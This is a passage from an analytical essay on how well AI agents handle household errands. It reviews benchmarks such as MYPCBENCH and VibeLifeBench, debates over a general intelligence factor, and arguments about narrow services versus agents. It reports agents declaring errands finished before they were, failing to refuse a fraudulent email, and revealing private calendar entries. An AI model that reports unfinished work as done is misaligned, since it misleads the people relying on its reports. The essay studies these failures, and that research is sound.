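*EverydayBench* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is a newer test of live web tasks that includes stronger models. It gave 23 combinations of agent and model 77 tasks, such as finding a bag for under $75 that is suitable for a full day's backpacking. Any answer can pass if it meets the stated conditions and the pages the agent cites support it. Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1 tied for first, each passing 42 of the 77 tasks (54.55%). Most of this work is research and planning, so the scores don't show that newer models have learned to finish a checkout.

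Even the best agents in this test lost most of their marks on research, often because they claimed more than the cited page supported. Correct answers also went out of date. Huang and colleagues regraded one set of answers 30 days later, against the web pages as they were by then, and the average score fell from 69% to 61%. An agent that compares holiday camps in February should check the prices and dates again before booking in March.

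### Errands that cross many apps

Most household errands draw on several accounts, and this seems to make them much harder. Jang, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *MYPCBENCH*, built a computer for one fictional user, Michael Scott from the television comedy *The Office*. It has imitations of 17 popular services, including a bank, a calendar and a food delivery app. The records, which include 2,398 emails and 1,812 bank transactions, are consistent across services. For instance, a trip to Philadelphia appears in the calendar, the airline app, the bank account and the browsing history.

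The 184 errands include sending a colleague $100 and working out whether Michael can afford two holidays four weeks apart. Claude Opus 4.6, the best of the six models, completed 55.4% of them in full. It completed 66% of the errands that needed a single app and 36% of those that needed seven or more. The other five models also did worse as the number of apps increased, and three of them completed none of the errands that needed seven or more.

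That group has only 22 errands, and each model tried each errand once, so the 36% represents eight successes. The models are also old, and newer ones such as Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6 Astra would probably do better. Without new results, it's hard to tell whether the gap between simple and complicated errands has narrowed.

Jang and colleagues sorted the reasons for failed criteria into five types. These are the totals for all six models:

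| What the agent did | Failed criteria |
|---|---|
| Declared the errand finished too early | 354 |
| Never opened an app that the errand needed | 323 |
| Gave up at an error, a slow page or a puzzle for detecting bots | 129 |
| Started a document or spreadsheet but didn't save or export it | 47 |
| Invented a fact about Michael instead of looking it up | 31 |

Most of the failed criteria involved work that the agents left out. One agent, for example, visited nine apps but never opened the restaurant app in which it had to reserve a table. Invented facts, probably the best-known fault of language models, were the rarest type of failure. The mix of failures depends on the model. Two OpenAI models accounted for 235 of the 354 early finishes.

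Eleven errands were questions about habits that Michael had never written down, such as how much he usually tips on food deliveries, and Claude Opus 4.6 got 82% of them right. This is encouraging for household use, because an agent may likewise be able to work out from a year of grocery orders that a family never finishes its lentils.

### A month of planning for Japan

Booking camps takes months, and things change during that time without the agent being notified. *VibeLifeBench* (2026), from the Chinese company Xiaohongshu's Dots Studio and Evolvent AI, has 200 tasks with a median length of 29 simulated days. About a fifth of the events are silent, meaning that something such as a flight time or a road closure changes in the simulated records and the agent learns of it only by checking.

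In the test's main example, Li Wei, a product manager in Shanghai, is taking her parents to Japan for 20 days and can spend at most 60,000 yuan. The agent begins with files about the family. Her father takes insulin, mustn't go more than three hours without food and can walk about four kilometres a day. Her mother's passport expires on 8 November, which is too soon under the simulated entry rules.

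The files also set out the agent's authority. It may book refundable flights and hotels within the budget. It must ask before making any single payment over 5,000 yuan or changing a confirmed booking, and it must never put passport numbers in the body of an email.

Li Wei sends only seven messages between 17 April and 16 May. Much of the work comes from other events:

- On 18 April the visa rules for travellers over 60 change. A fraudulent email also arrives, asking for a fee to speed up the visas.
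- On 19 April the airline switches to a different aircraft, so the agent should choose the family's seats again.
- On 21 April the visa system blocks the mother's application because of her passport. The agent could have seen this coming from the files it had on the first day.
- On 23 April a travel pass for Hakone turns out to be cheaper on the spot. The agent should do nothing.
- On 26 April Li Wei asks the agent to finish all the bookings that day, because she won't be available afterwards.
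- On 27 and 28 April an uncertain typhoon forecast becomes a confident one, with landfall in the Kansai region on 11 and 12 May. The agent should draw up another plan for that part of the trip and wait for approval.
- On 16 May the flight home is more than four hours late, which entitles the family to use an airport lounge.

The seven models in the test made many of the same mistakes. They didn't choose new seats, raise the passport problem before picking flights, save a second plan for Kansai or keep a running total of the spending. No run refused the fraudulent email, though this doesn't show that any run paid.

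Across all 200 tasks, Claude Opus 5 had the highest average score, 32.5 out of 100. The score for a task is the share of points the agent earns on a list of weighted checks, with a median of 58 checks per task, so an average of 32.5 doesn't mean that it completed a third of the tasks. Claude Opus 5 scored 51.1 on shopping and 41.0 on travel, but only 25.4 on renting a home. Its scores also varied a good deal between runs of the same task. Counting only its best run on each task would raise its average to 41.2, and counting only its worst would lower it to 23.8.

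The grading is strict in much the same way as the dinner task's. Many of the heavily weighted checks require a lasting record, such as a note or a calendar entry, so an agent that gave Li Wei the right warning in a chat message could still lose marks. The requirement is reasonable for a plan that has to last a month, because a warning on 18 April is of little use if neither the agent nor Li Wei can find it on 26 April.

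*VibeLifeBench* is still the best available indication of how long an agent can keep a plan accurate. Every model's pass rate on checks was 10 to 15 percentage points lower in the last third of a task than in the first third. Claude Opus 5 fell from 52.0% to 37.7%. The models tested did not include Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6 Astra.

### Facts the agent has and needs nobody mentions

A parent might get a good result from an agent and still have done most of the thinking. *π-BENCH* (2026), by researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University and other institutions, measures the quality of the result separately from how much the agent worked out for itself. Its 100 tasks come from five simulated users, including a pharmacist and a marketer, who leave some of their needs unstated. An agent gets credit for an unstated need if it meets the need without prompting or asks a question that brings it out.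 Otherwise, the simulated user eventually states the need.

Kimi K2.5 and GPT-5.4 ended up meeting similar shares of the requirements, 61.6% and 65.6%. But GPT-5.4 handled 67.0% of the unstated needs without being asked, compared with 43.1% for Kimi K2.5. A parent using Kimi K2.5 might have to send six more messages to get a decent meal plan.

Earlier sessions helped the agents mainly with unstated needs. When the researchers removed the related sessions, the share of these needs that the agents dealt with fell by 9.5 percentage points, while the quality of the finished work fell by only 2.5 points. The users' tasks are mostly professional, so the exact numbers may not apply to families.

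An agent may not find a fact even when it is on record. *LifeVal* (Yang, Proehl and colleagues, 2026) describes an OpenAI test of 169 consumer tasks that uses people's real ChatGPT histories, with identifying details removed. The task writers noted where each necessary fact was stored. The agent met the criterion 33% of the time when the fact was only in a past conversation, 48% when it was in ChatGPT's saved memories, and 56% when it was in the background notes that came with the task. Moving facts from those notes into old conversations lowered the 56% figure to 41.5%.

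The agents often searched the old conversations by keyword. This could easily fail in a family's messages, where a search for "allergy" won't find "the biscuits that made her lips swell". It would help if the harness saved such facts in a separate list as soon as they came up.

Yang and colleagues found that GPT-6 Astra did better overall than OpenAI's earlier models, but a larger share of its failures came from not completing a required action or from reporting that it couldn't find or verify something. They connect this with the model's better alignment, meaning it stays closer to what its makers and users intend. A parent may prefer an agent that reports it can't find the doctor's phone number to one that guesses, even though both would fail the task.

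Other researchers are trying to measure when an agent should ask the user a question. Only the user knows some details of a task, and *iPrefBench* (2026) counts how many of these an agent asks for and how many of its questions are unnecessary. The tasks in *JarvisBench* (2026) contain a decision that the user should make, but that becomes apparent only after the agent has started work. This is common in households, for instance when one child gets a place at camp and the other doesn't.

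### Why small errors don't simply multiply

A simple calculation seems to rule out long errands. Suppose booking a summer of camps takes 50 actions and the agent gets each one right 99% of the time. Its chance of making no mistakes is 0.99 to the power 50, or about 61%. At 95% per action, the chance is about 8%.

This calculation treats every mistake as final, but an agent that types the wrong birthday may see the error on the confirmation page and correct it. If it corrects four out of five mistakes, only 0.2% of its actions leave a lasting error. The chance of finishing 50 actions without one is 0.998^50, or about 90%.

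The calculation also assumes that mistakes are independent, but the test results suggest that they tend to occur together. In the test by Jang and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.6 earned 81.8% of the available marks, and an errand had 6.5 criteria on average. If it had passed or failed each criterion independently, it would have met all of them in only about 27% of errands, but it did so in 55.4%. The comparison is rough because the criteria have different weights and some errands have more criteria than others. One mistake can cause several failures. For example, an agent that never opens the restaurant app will fail every criterion that depends on the reservation.

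Similarly, GPT-6 Astra passed some tasks nearly every time and others almost never in the test by Koc and colleagues, so trying again helped less than its average pass rate suggests. It passed 62.5% of its attempts overall. If every attempt at every task had the same chance of success, all three attempts at a task would pass 24% of the time, and at least one would pass 95% of the time. The actual figures were 48.8% and 75.1%.

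The length of an errand may therefore matter less than whether it contains a step that the agent can't do. If 49 steps of an errand always succeed and the other succeeds 61% of the time, the errand has the same overall chance of success as one with 50 steps that each succeed 99% of the time. But a parent can make the first errand reliable by taking over the weak step. The results of *VibeLifeBench* are fairly consistent with this, since scores had almost no correlation with how many days a task lasted. The pass rate was lower late in a task, but this may come partly from changes that the agent missed earlier.

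Agents can't repair every mistake. Some mistakes leave no sign, such as an email the agent never read or a cake recipe without baking powder. Even when an agent notices a mistake, it has to find another approach, and the long failed runs on real websites show that some agents just keep trying the same thing. Some actions also can't be undone, such as giving up a place in a full camp.

Self-correction is probably most useful for fixed steps, where a program can check the result. There is no comparable way to check whether someone who said "I don't mind" meant yes.

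### How people would do

It is hard to interpret these scores without knowing how people would do on the same tasks, and the new errand tests don't seem to include a human score. The 153 tasks on real websites come closest, because a person completed each one to provide a reference. That shows the tasks are possible, but not how often an ordinary customer would get them right on the first try.

Yang and colleagues cite human scores for two older tests of computer use. People completed 78% of the tasks in WebArena, which uses copies of websites, and 72% of those in OSWorld, which uses desktop software. The first agents completed 14% and 12%. By early 2026, GPT-5.4 scored 67% and 75% on revised versions of the two tests. The revisions prevent an exact comparison, but agents were by then near the human level on such tasks.

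The same GPT-5.4 scored 6.5% in the test by Zhang and colleagues, where it averaged 13 tool calls per task and often stopped early. Its OSWorld result suggests that it could use the websites. It probably failed because it stopped too soon or wouldn't take the last step, which a different harness or further training might change.

If people fail a quarter of the tasks in a test of ordinary computer use, even a careful person wouldn't get 100% on the errand tests. Many parents would forget to name five files in a note about dinner. But parents already know about the allergy and the school pickup, which gives them a large advantage over an agent. It would be fairer to compare the agent with a new babysitter who has just received 188 files about the family.

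### The same failures in the three errands

The failures in these tests would affect at least 11 of the 16 open-ended steps in the meal, camp and clothes errands, along with several fixed and specialist steps. Matching failures to steps takes some judgement, since none of the tests follows one of these errands from beginning to end.

| Failure | Test | Open-ended steps affected | Other steps affected |
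|---|---|---|---|
| Missing a fact in an old conversation | Yang and colleagues | Learn who eats what; fill in medical forms; answer buyers' questions | |
| Missing a change that nobody announced | *VibeLifeBench* | Adjust dinners when plans change; notice that the children need cover; answer camp offers | |
| Leaving the user to spell out a need | *π-BENCH* | Choose dishes; decide whether to hold a fallback | |
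| Skipping an app or finishing too early | Jang and colleagues | Line up with friends | Compare shops |
| Not refusing a fraudulent email | *VibeLifeBench* | Spot fraud | |
| Claiming more than the evidence supports | Huang and colleagues | Write an honest listing | Find camps |
| Stopping before the final submission | Zhang and colleagues | | Order groceries; pay for camps |

Comparing shops, ordering and paying are fixed steps, so better software around the model could prevent many of those failures. A checklist could stop an agent from declaring the shopping finished before it had opened both supermarkets' sites, and ordinary code could place the order once a parent had approved the basket. Software can also help with open-ended steps, such as by rereading the inbox every morning, but something still has to recognise that the grandmother's hip operation affects plans for August.

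The five remaining open-ended steps are handling substitutions, asking the child, deciding which clothes to part with, bargaining and settling disputes. In separate tests of bargaining, agents often gave too much away. For the other four, a family has little evidence except its own experience with the agent.

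## Whether skill at errands comes with skill at everything else

A company that sells a narrow household assistant is in effect claiming that an agent can be good at errands without being good at much else. If skill at errands always comes with broader skill, an agent that can book a summer of camps will also be good at many jobs its maker never mentions, some of which could be dangerous. Psychologists have studied a similar question about people for more than a century. One of their main tools is the general factor, a single statistical dimension that accounts for most of the difference between test-takers across many tests.

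### Computing a general factor

Charles Spearman observed in 1904 that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, even when the tests seem to have little in common. A correlation measures how closely two sets of scores move together, from −1 through 0 (no straight-line relation) to 1. Suppose researchers give many AI models three tests and find these correlations (the numbers are invented):

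| | Mathematics | Coding | Errands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 1 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Coding | 0.8 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Errands | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

The researchers first rescale the scores so that each test has the same spread (a variance of 1). They then calculate the factor as a weighted total of the three scores, choosing the weights that make this total vary as much as possible from model to model.

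You can find those weights by hand, starting with a weight of 1 for each test. Multiplying each entry in a row of the table by the matching weight and adding up the results gives row totals of 2.3, 2.3 and 2.0. Dividing these by the largest gives new weights of 1, 1 and 0.87. Another round gives 1, 1 and 0.84, and after a few more the weights settle at 1, 1 and 0.82. From then on, each round multiplies every weight by 2.21 before the division, and 2.21 is the variance the factor accounts for. The three tests have a total variance of 3, so the factor's share is 2.21 ÷ 3, or 74%.

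That 74% is an average over the three tests, and it hides a large difference between them. Each test has a loading, which is its correlation with the factor, and the square of the loading gives the factor's share for that test. The loadings are 0.91 for both mathematics and coding and 0.75 for errands, so the factor accounts for 83% of the differences in mathematics and in coding, but only 56% of those in errands.

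A factor also describes how models differ from one another, not how good any of them is. If three models score 60, 80 and 98 in mathematics and 20, 40 and 58 on errands, the correlation between the two sets of scores is 1, even though every model scores 40 points lower on errands.

### One factor in language models

Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, applied a closely related calculation to 156 models and ten widely used tests. One factor accounted for 75% of the variance. A test of graduate-level science questions had the highest loading, 0.943.

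None of the ten tests is about households. The closest is probably τ-Bench, in which an agent handles customer-service requests under a written policy. It had a loading of 0.818, and Terminal Bench, in which agents work through a computer's command line, had a loading of 0.834. The factor therefore accounts for 67% of the variation in scores on τ-Bench and 70% on Terminal Bench. About a third of the variation on τ-Bench comes from other things, including chance.

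Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, found an even larger factor. It accounted for 90% of the variance among 19 models on five tests of knowledge, mathematics, coding and science, whereas the usual figure for people is 40% to 60%. Krakauer also split the models by release date, using four of the five tests:

| Release dates | Models | Factor's share of the variance |
|---|---|---|
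| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 80% |
| From September 2024 into 2025 | 4 | 64% |

Krakauer thinks specialisation caused the fall from 92% to 64%. Until early 2024 most laboratories were training ever larger models on ever more text, and after that some added long chains of reasoning or extra training on code. But the 64% comes from four models on four tests, which is too few models to tell a pattern from chance. A fall from 92% to 77% on all five tests, with seven models in each of two periods, is somewhat firmer evidence. Even that fall may be partly due to the tests, because once most models score near the top, chance accounts for more of the remaining differences.

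Krakauer also argues that the factor hides trade-offs between skills. After the factor was subtracted, most pairs of tests had negative correlations, with an average of −0.24. But when five tests contribute about equally to a factor, subtracting it forces the remaining correlations to average about −0.25, whether or not any skill comes at the expense of another. Individual pairs are more informative. The lowest correlation was −0.80, between school arithmetic and graduate-level science.

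### Why the scores might rise together

A large factor can arise without a single underlying ability. Later models are better at nearly everything, so pooling models from several years produces high correlations on its own. To measure this effect, Krakauer predicted each score from the model's release date and analysed only the remainder. The factor's share on the five tests dropped from 90% to 77%, so progress over time explains some of the factor but not most of it.

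Shared training data is harder to rule out. Developers train their models on overlapping collections of internet text, which contain recipes, legal advice and geometry, so a model that learns more from that text gets better at all three. Developers also know which tests customers look at and can train with them in mind. An earlier analysis of 591 models by Ilić and Gignac, which Krakauer cites, found a factor that accounted for 66% of the variance. They preferred to describe it as achievement, like that of a well-taught pupil, and found little evidence of an ability to reason about new problems.

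The dominant factor may also reflect model size. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, argues that it often just stands in for the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. Psychologists' methods don't account for size because human test-takers have no equivalent. Kearns built a statistical model in which size influences several separate abilities, which in turn influence the scores. The statistical model no longer needed the dominant factor when fitted to results from a public leaderboard, and it predicted scores on new tests more accurately than size-based methods that didn't account for measurement error.

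Tests may also use some of the same small skills. The psychologist Godfrey Thomson pointed out in 1916 that this overlap alone can produce a general factor. Planning dinners and booking camps both require reading messages, comparing dates and adding up prices, so an agent that improves at any of these will improve at both errands. The general factor would then summarise performance across errands without causing it.

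Kearns gives a further reason for caution about what a factor measures, which is that test scores can be wrong. A model may have seen the questions in training, the answer key may have errors, or a developer may have reported only its best results. Changing the names in an arithmetic problem can also shift a model's score. Combining many tests evens out faults found in only one of them, but it can't remove a fault they all share.

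Under any of these explanations, someone judging a household agent can roughly predict how good an existing model will be at one job from how good it is at others. But if the correlation comes from size, or from everyone training on the same text, a company that built its model differently might produce one that doesn't fit the correlation. That would be much harder if a single ability were behind all the tests.

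### Errand scores beside a general index

The most direct check is to compare models' scores on errands with their scores on everything else. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, combines results in knowledge, coding, science and office work into one index. Five product lines have both a score on this index and a pass rate on everyday tasks from Koc and colleagues. Only GPT-6 Astra and DeepSeek V4 Pro appear in both sources under the same name. For the other three lines, the index score is for an earlier model.

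| Model on the index | Index score | Model in the errand test | Errand pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 53 | GPT-6 Astra | 62.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 53 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 61.9% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 51 | Claude Opus 5.5 | 47.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 47 | GPT-6.1 Sol | 61.4% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 36 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 21.1% |

The rank correlation, which compares the order of the models and ignores the distances between them, is 0.87. The first two models tie on the index, and Opus and Sol change places.

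This is very little data. A random order would agree at least this well one time in 20. Without DeepSeek, the correlation falls to 0.74, which a random order would match one time in six. The index also includes a test of automating work across business apps, so some of the agreement may come from measuring similar skills twice. The result is consistent with errand skill broadly following general skill, but it couldn't reveal a moderate exception.

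The older Opus led Sol by 4 points on the index, but the newer Opus finished 14 points behind Sol on errands. This swap may only mean that Sol improved more between versions. Price is also a poor guide to skill at errands. An attempt at one of the everyday tasks cost about $1.10 with GPT-6 Astra and $0.19 with GPT-6.1 Sol, for almost the same pass rate. If price even roughly reflects a model's size, then size isn't the only thing that affects how well it does errands.

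General capability and skill at errands can also be compared within one model, by changing how much it reasons while its training stays the same. According to Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra*, the model scores 43 on a newer version of the index at low effort, 52 at medium and 55 at high. In the test by Koc and colleagues, the same settings gave pass rates of 60.1%, 63.2% and 64.3%. From low to high effort, the index score rose by 28% but the errand pass rate rose by only 7%. Gemini 4 Carbon got worse at errands with more reasoning, falling from 60.4% to 56.3%. Extra reasoning seems to help these agents less with errands than with the tasks in the index.

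An overall score can also miss differences in care. Koc and colleagues included criteria for avoiding harmful or prohibited steps, such as revealing a private calendar entry. Gemini 4 Carbon's pass rate was less than four points below GPT-6 Astra's, but it failed at least one of these criteria in 20.6% of attempts, compared with 9.4% for GPT-6 Astra. Some of those failures were omissions, so the gap doesn't only reflect a difference in caution.

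### Mathematics and errands

The strongest evidence against a close link is that a model can excel at mathematics and still often fail at errands. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level problems, and has helped to solve long-open problems in mathematics. The model also scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of small games in which the player has to work out the rules and the aim without instructions. Yet it fails more than a third of its attempts at everyday requests such as choosing a restaurant for four friends.

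Errands that last for weeks look harder still. Agents did poorly in month-long simulations, often missing changes that nobody told them about. GPT-6 Astra wasn't among the models tested, so the comparison with its performance in mathematics is indirect.

Percentages from different tests aren't directly comparable. A mathematics problem usually has one answer to check, while an everyday task requires the agent to meet several criteria at once. A harder mathematics test or a more lenient errand test would narrow the gap between the scores.

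There is probably also a real difference between the two kinds of work. A mathematics problem states everything the solver needs, and nothing changes while the solver thinks. In an errand, the important fact may be in an old message, or the airline may have changed the flight since yesterday. Mathematics is also easier to practise, because a program can check millions of answers during training but can't check whether a family was pleased with its dinners.

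Haznitrama and colleagues found a small-scale version of this difference. In one of their tests, the player opens boxes to find hidden tokens and should avoid boxes that can't contain one. Eleven people had trouble remembering what they had done, scoring 0.90 out of 1 from memory and 0.98 with a record of their moves. The models always had the full record, yet several scored close to zero on the hardest version with pictures because they had trouble using the information in front of them. An agent makes a similar mistake when it has the email about the closed restaurant and recommends the restaurant anyway.

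None of this contradicts the general factor. The models best at mathematics can also be the best at errands, even if every model is much worse at errands than at mathematics. The contrast is also of limited help to someone selling a narrow assistant, because it shows that great skill elsewhere doesn't guarantee skill at errands, and the seller needs evidence that a system can be good at errands without great skill elsewhere. None of the five product lines in the table provides such evidence, but all five consist of general-purpose models, so a specialised system could still be an exception.

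### What evidence from people can show

The psychologist Linda Gottfredson made the best-known case that everyday life depends on general intelligence in a 1997 article, "Why g matters: The complexity of everyday life". Psychologists use g to mean the general factor in people. Gottfredson drew on studies of job performance and on a large survey of adult literacy in the United States, whose tasks included writing a letter about an error on a credit card bill and working out the cost of carpet for a room. People's scores on the different kinds of task were closely related, and Gottfredson argued that complexity made a task hard, whatever its subject. A small advantage on each task could therefore add up over a lifetime of bills, forms and timetables.

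If the same held for machines, models would keep getting better at errands as their general ability improved, and an assistant that was excellent at errands but poor at everything else would be very unusual. But Gottfredson's evidence is about differences between people, who have similar brains and mostly learn to run a home in similar ways. Two AI models can differ far more than two people do in what they have practised and can remember. The literacy survey also gave people each task on paper, so it measured whether they could write the letter, but not whether they would notice the error on the bill or remember to post the letter on Monday.

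People with high IQs can still be very bad at errands. In 1991 the neuropsychologists Tim Shallice and Paul Burgess described three patients with frontal lobe damage from head injuries. All three had IQs well above average and did well on many other tests, but their daily lives were disorganised. Shallice and Burgess sent them to a shopping street with a list of simple errands. They had to buy a few items, such as a loaf of bread, be at a certain place at a certain time and find out some facts, such as which place in Britain had been coldest the day before. They also had to follow rules, such as spending as little as possible. The patients were less efficient than healthy people, broke more rules and left more errands undone.

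Each errand on the list was easy. The difficulty was keeping several aims in mind and acting on each at the right moment without a reminder. Shallice and Burgess suggested that the patients formed intentions normally, but that these didn't come to mind when needed. Agents that never open the restaurant app, or don't notice that a flight time has changed, fail in ways that look much the same.

The resemblance doesn't mean the causes are the same. An agent may miss the flight change only because its harness never starts it at the right time, which a scheduled check would fix. Three patients also can't show how often healthy people are highly intelligent but bad at errands, and Gottfredson's averages are compatible with rare exceptions. The patients do show that a high score on ordinary tests isn't enough for errands, even for a human. All three had plenty of general ability, so their cases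 aren't evidence that skill at errands can survive without it.

### Whether practice in simulations carries over

A general factor describes existing models, but it doesn't explain how a model gets good at errands or whether it has to practise on real ones. The need for real practice depends on transfer, which is when skill gained on one kind of task shows up on another. If transfer is strong, a company could train a model on games, code and simulated shops and get a good household agent almost as a by-product. If it is weak, the model needs a long period of real use to learn each errand.

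Ajeya Cotra and Arvind Narayanan debated this question in *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?* (April 2025), using examples such as booking travel and planning a wedding. Cotra was then a senior adviser at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, and Narayanan is a computer scientist at Princeton University. Narayanan argued that the outside world limits how fast agents that do such tasks can improve, because they have to encounter unusual cases in real organisations before they can learn to handle them, and people may not want agents to learn on them. He also said that, in his experience, AI research tools were already more useful than shopping agents, because a weak report does less harm than a wrong purchase.

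Cotra thought that practice on easily collected data might carry over much further. For example, she suggested that after ten million rounds of video games, a model might need only 10,000 examples of long real-world work, rather than ten million, to do a lawyer's job. She also disagreed about why agents were unreliable. She thought they still lacked one or two abilities, above all noticing and correcting their own mistakes and learning from few examples. Once those abilities reached human level, agents might become reliable without years of collecting examples of their failures.

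Narayanan was specific about what would change his mind:

- Strong transfer from games to open-ended tasks, or truly convincing simulations, would count against his view.
- The most convincing experiment would be to develop a real-world skill, such as wedding planning, entirely or mostly in a laboratory.
- An agent reliable enough for shopping or planning a wedding would be "super convincing", even if it was too slow and expensive to sell.
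- A general assistant that worked out of the box in 2025 or 2026, sending emails and booking flights well enough that he wanted to use it, would be "a big shift".

Cotra was less explicit about what would change her mind. She described a range of possibilities, from one brilliant algorithm to billions of examples for each job, and hoped the truth was near the latter. Evidence that every new errand needs its own large collection of real examples would presumably move her towards Narayanan's position.

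General assistants that can send emails and book travel, such as Muse, arrived within the period Cotra named. OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra can take on "many time-consuming life tasks". On OSWorld 2.0, a simulated test of computer use, it scored 72.6% and took about 40 minutes per task, compared with 65.7% and about 75 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol. Narayanan's condition about a usable assistant is at least nearly met, though only he can judge whether he wants to use one.

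His condition about reliability has not been met. He said in 2025 that he had seen no sign that more computing power alone could make agents reliable. He still seems to be right about errands, since extra reasoning raised GPT-6 Astra's pass rate so little. A family can't yet get errands done reliably by paying more for an agent that triple-checks everything.

The evidence on transfer is only suggestive. GPT-6 Astra has nearly mastered unfamiliar games, and it is one of the best models at errands. It also passed 64.7% of the everyday tasks in Codex, which OpenAI built for programmers, and 62.4% in OpenClaw, a harness for personal assistants. Both results fit Cotra's view, but OpenAI could have got the same results by also training the model on thousands of simulated shopping trips and calendars. Cotra said during the exchange that outsiders can't measure transfer without knowing what a model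 was trained on. A developer could provide much of the missing evidence by publishing a model's errand scores from before and after its first training on errands.

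## Whether narrow tools or narrow models could do the errands

The agents with the best errand scores all run on general-purpose models, but that may only reflect what companies have chosen to build. A company that wanted to avoid general ability could assemble a household assistant from many single-purpose programs, or train one model to do errands and little else.

### Many bounded services

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) made the fullest case for assembling narrow parts. He wrote that people value AI for the services it provides, such as driving a car or proving a theorem, and that no single service requires every ability. A large enough collection of services, which he called comprehensive AI services, could do everything people want done. He was arguing against a common picture of advanced AI as one agent that improves itself and pursues its own goals.

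Drexler's model of a safe service is translation, where the system takes in text, produces a translation, and is then finished. More knowledge of history, psychology and chemistry makes the system better at translating, but if developers train it for both quality and efficiency, it will use that knowledge only to translate. So a service in Drexler's sense may be trained very broadly even though its use is narrow.

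Drexler's main evidence was how organisations work. A company employs separate people for organic chemistry, finance and customer relations because each can learn and do their job without knowing much about the others' work. He found the same pattern inside a translation network from 2017. One component sent each fragment of a sentence to a few of several thousand small sub-networks, which came to specialise in different aspects of language during training without anyone assigning the specialities.

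To match tasks to services, Drexler imagined a map on which similar tasks are close together and each service covers an area. Software converts a task's description into a long list of numbers, which gives its position on the map, and looks for the nearest service. Drexler cited an existing method that finds 100 near neighbours among more than ten million items in milliseconds, and that Alibaba used to recommend products.

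No existing service will cover some tasks. For these, Drexler proposed slower and more expensive services that build new ones. A collection of narrow services might then handle unfamiliar tasks as well as many known ones.

### What joins the services

Booking camps is a fair test of this idea, since six of its 12 steps are fixed or specialist. One service could extract dates, ages and prices from camp websites. Others could check the children's ages, fit the weeks together, enrol the children at 7 a.m., pay, and watch the inbox for waiting-list offers. A procedure written in advance could run these services in order. If the parents said in January which weeks they needed and which camps each child liked, this might do most of the booking without a general-purpose model.

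Messages like the grandmother's email about her hip operation are harder to route. Matching by similarity would probably send the email to a calendar or medical-appointment service, because it has little resemblance to a camp booking. Connecting it to a camp-booking service requires recognising that the operation affects childcare in August.

The offer of a place at circus camp in May raises the same problem. Separate services could work out the deadline, the withdrawal fee and the morning's driving, but something still has to recognise that leaving Priya on her own matters and that Maya's parents need to hear about it tonight.

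A critic can reply that this "something" is itself a general agent. It has to understand any message, know roughly what each service can do and notice when a result makes no sense.

Drexler accepted much of this. A complete collection of services would include one that coordinates the others and gives the user a single interface, and together they could do whatever people had hoped a well-behaved general agent would do. He wrote that "comprehensive" in his model means in effect what "general" means in artificial general intelligence. But he denied that all this ability has to be inside one self-modifying agent with goals of its own. He thought a coordinator needs little of its specialists' knowledge, just as the manager of a chemical plant needn't be a chemist. Developers can test each part separately and have one service check another's work.

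This answer is stronger for a chemical plant than for a household, because the plant's manager can hand most of the difficult work to specialists, while much of the difficult work in a household is coordination. Better camp-search and scheduling services wouldn't make it easier to tell what Maya meant by "I don't mind". Bounded services can reduce how often a household assistant needs general ability, but they don't seem to remove the need.

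The AI industry has also developed differently from what Drexler's report might suggest. Training a separate model for each task is wasteful when a company can train one large model and adapt it to thousands of tasks. A household assistant advertised as 20 specialised services could therefore be one general-purpose model with 20 sets of instructions. Each service would have a narrow use, and perhaps narrow authority, but the model behind it would still have general abilities.

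### Why tools tend to become agents

A parent could do the coordinating instead, using narrow services as tools. Gwern Branwen argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that such arrangements are unstable. A tool, in this sense, works out the best action and shows it to a person, whereas an agent also carries it out. Google Maps is a tool because it suggests a route but doesn't drive. A tool can have very general abilities, as a chatbot does, so the argument is more about whether a system may act than about how general it is. It applies to narrow services because someone has to act on their output.

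Branwen's economic argument relies on Amdahl's law, under which speeding up part of a process can save no more time than that part took. Suppose booking a summer of camps takes a parent ten hours, four of them on steps that narrow services can do. Even if the services were instant, the parent would still spend six hours. An agent that took over half of the remaining work would save another three. People also want the result more than the advice, or as Branwen puts it, "we want to be at our destination without doing any driving".

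Keeping a person involved can even make the results worse. Branwen describes a form of chess in which people play with the help of programs. At first, strong players chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. By about 2007, games were increasingly decided by human mistakes, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square.

He also argues that agents will be better at thinking as well as acting, because they can choose what to find out next. Suppose one of 50 camp listings gives no age limit. A tool that receives only the listings has to guess or leave a blank, but an agent can open the camp's website or email the organiser. An agent can also do a tool's job by only giving advice, so in principle the best agent should be at least as good as the best tool. Branwen notes that this assumes the agent has enough experience to learn when acting doesn't help. The unwanted cartons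 of eggs show that current agents haven't fully learned this.

The pressure is probably weaker in homes than in Branwen's example of high-frequency trading, where a system can't compete if a person causes half its delay. A family loses almost nothing if a parent approves the week's menu on Sunday evening. Branwen accepts that regulation and fear of rare disasters may slow or stop the adoption of agents. Drexler expected people to keep control of strategic decisions, where quality matters more than speed.

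The market so far gives some support to both. Google's CC leaves submitting and paying to a person, and families still want it. But Muse makes purchases, and the chief executive of Ollie, a family app, named Muse among the competitors that led Ollie to close. Of the three errands, the pressure seems strongest in selling clothes, because a slow reply can lose the sale.

### Training a model on errands alone

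A model trained only on errands would not acquire general ability in the first place. In *On the creation of narrow AI*, Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025) studied when such training can work. They began by observing that the best AI systems in any one field are now general. For example, the best models at mathematics can also answer questions about Roman history and home cooking.

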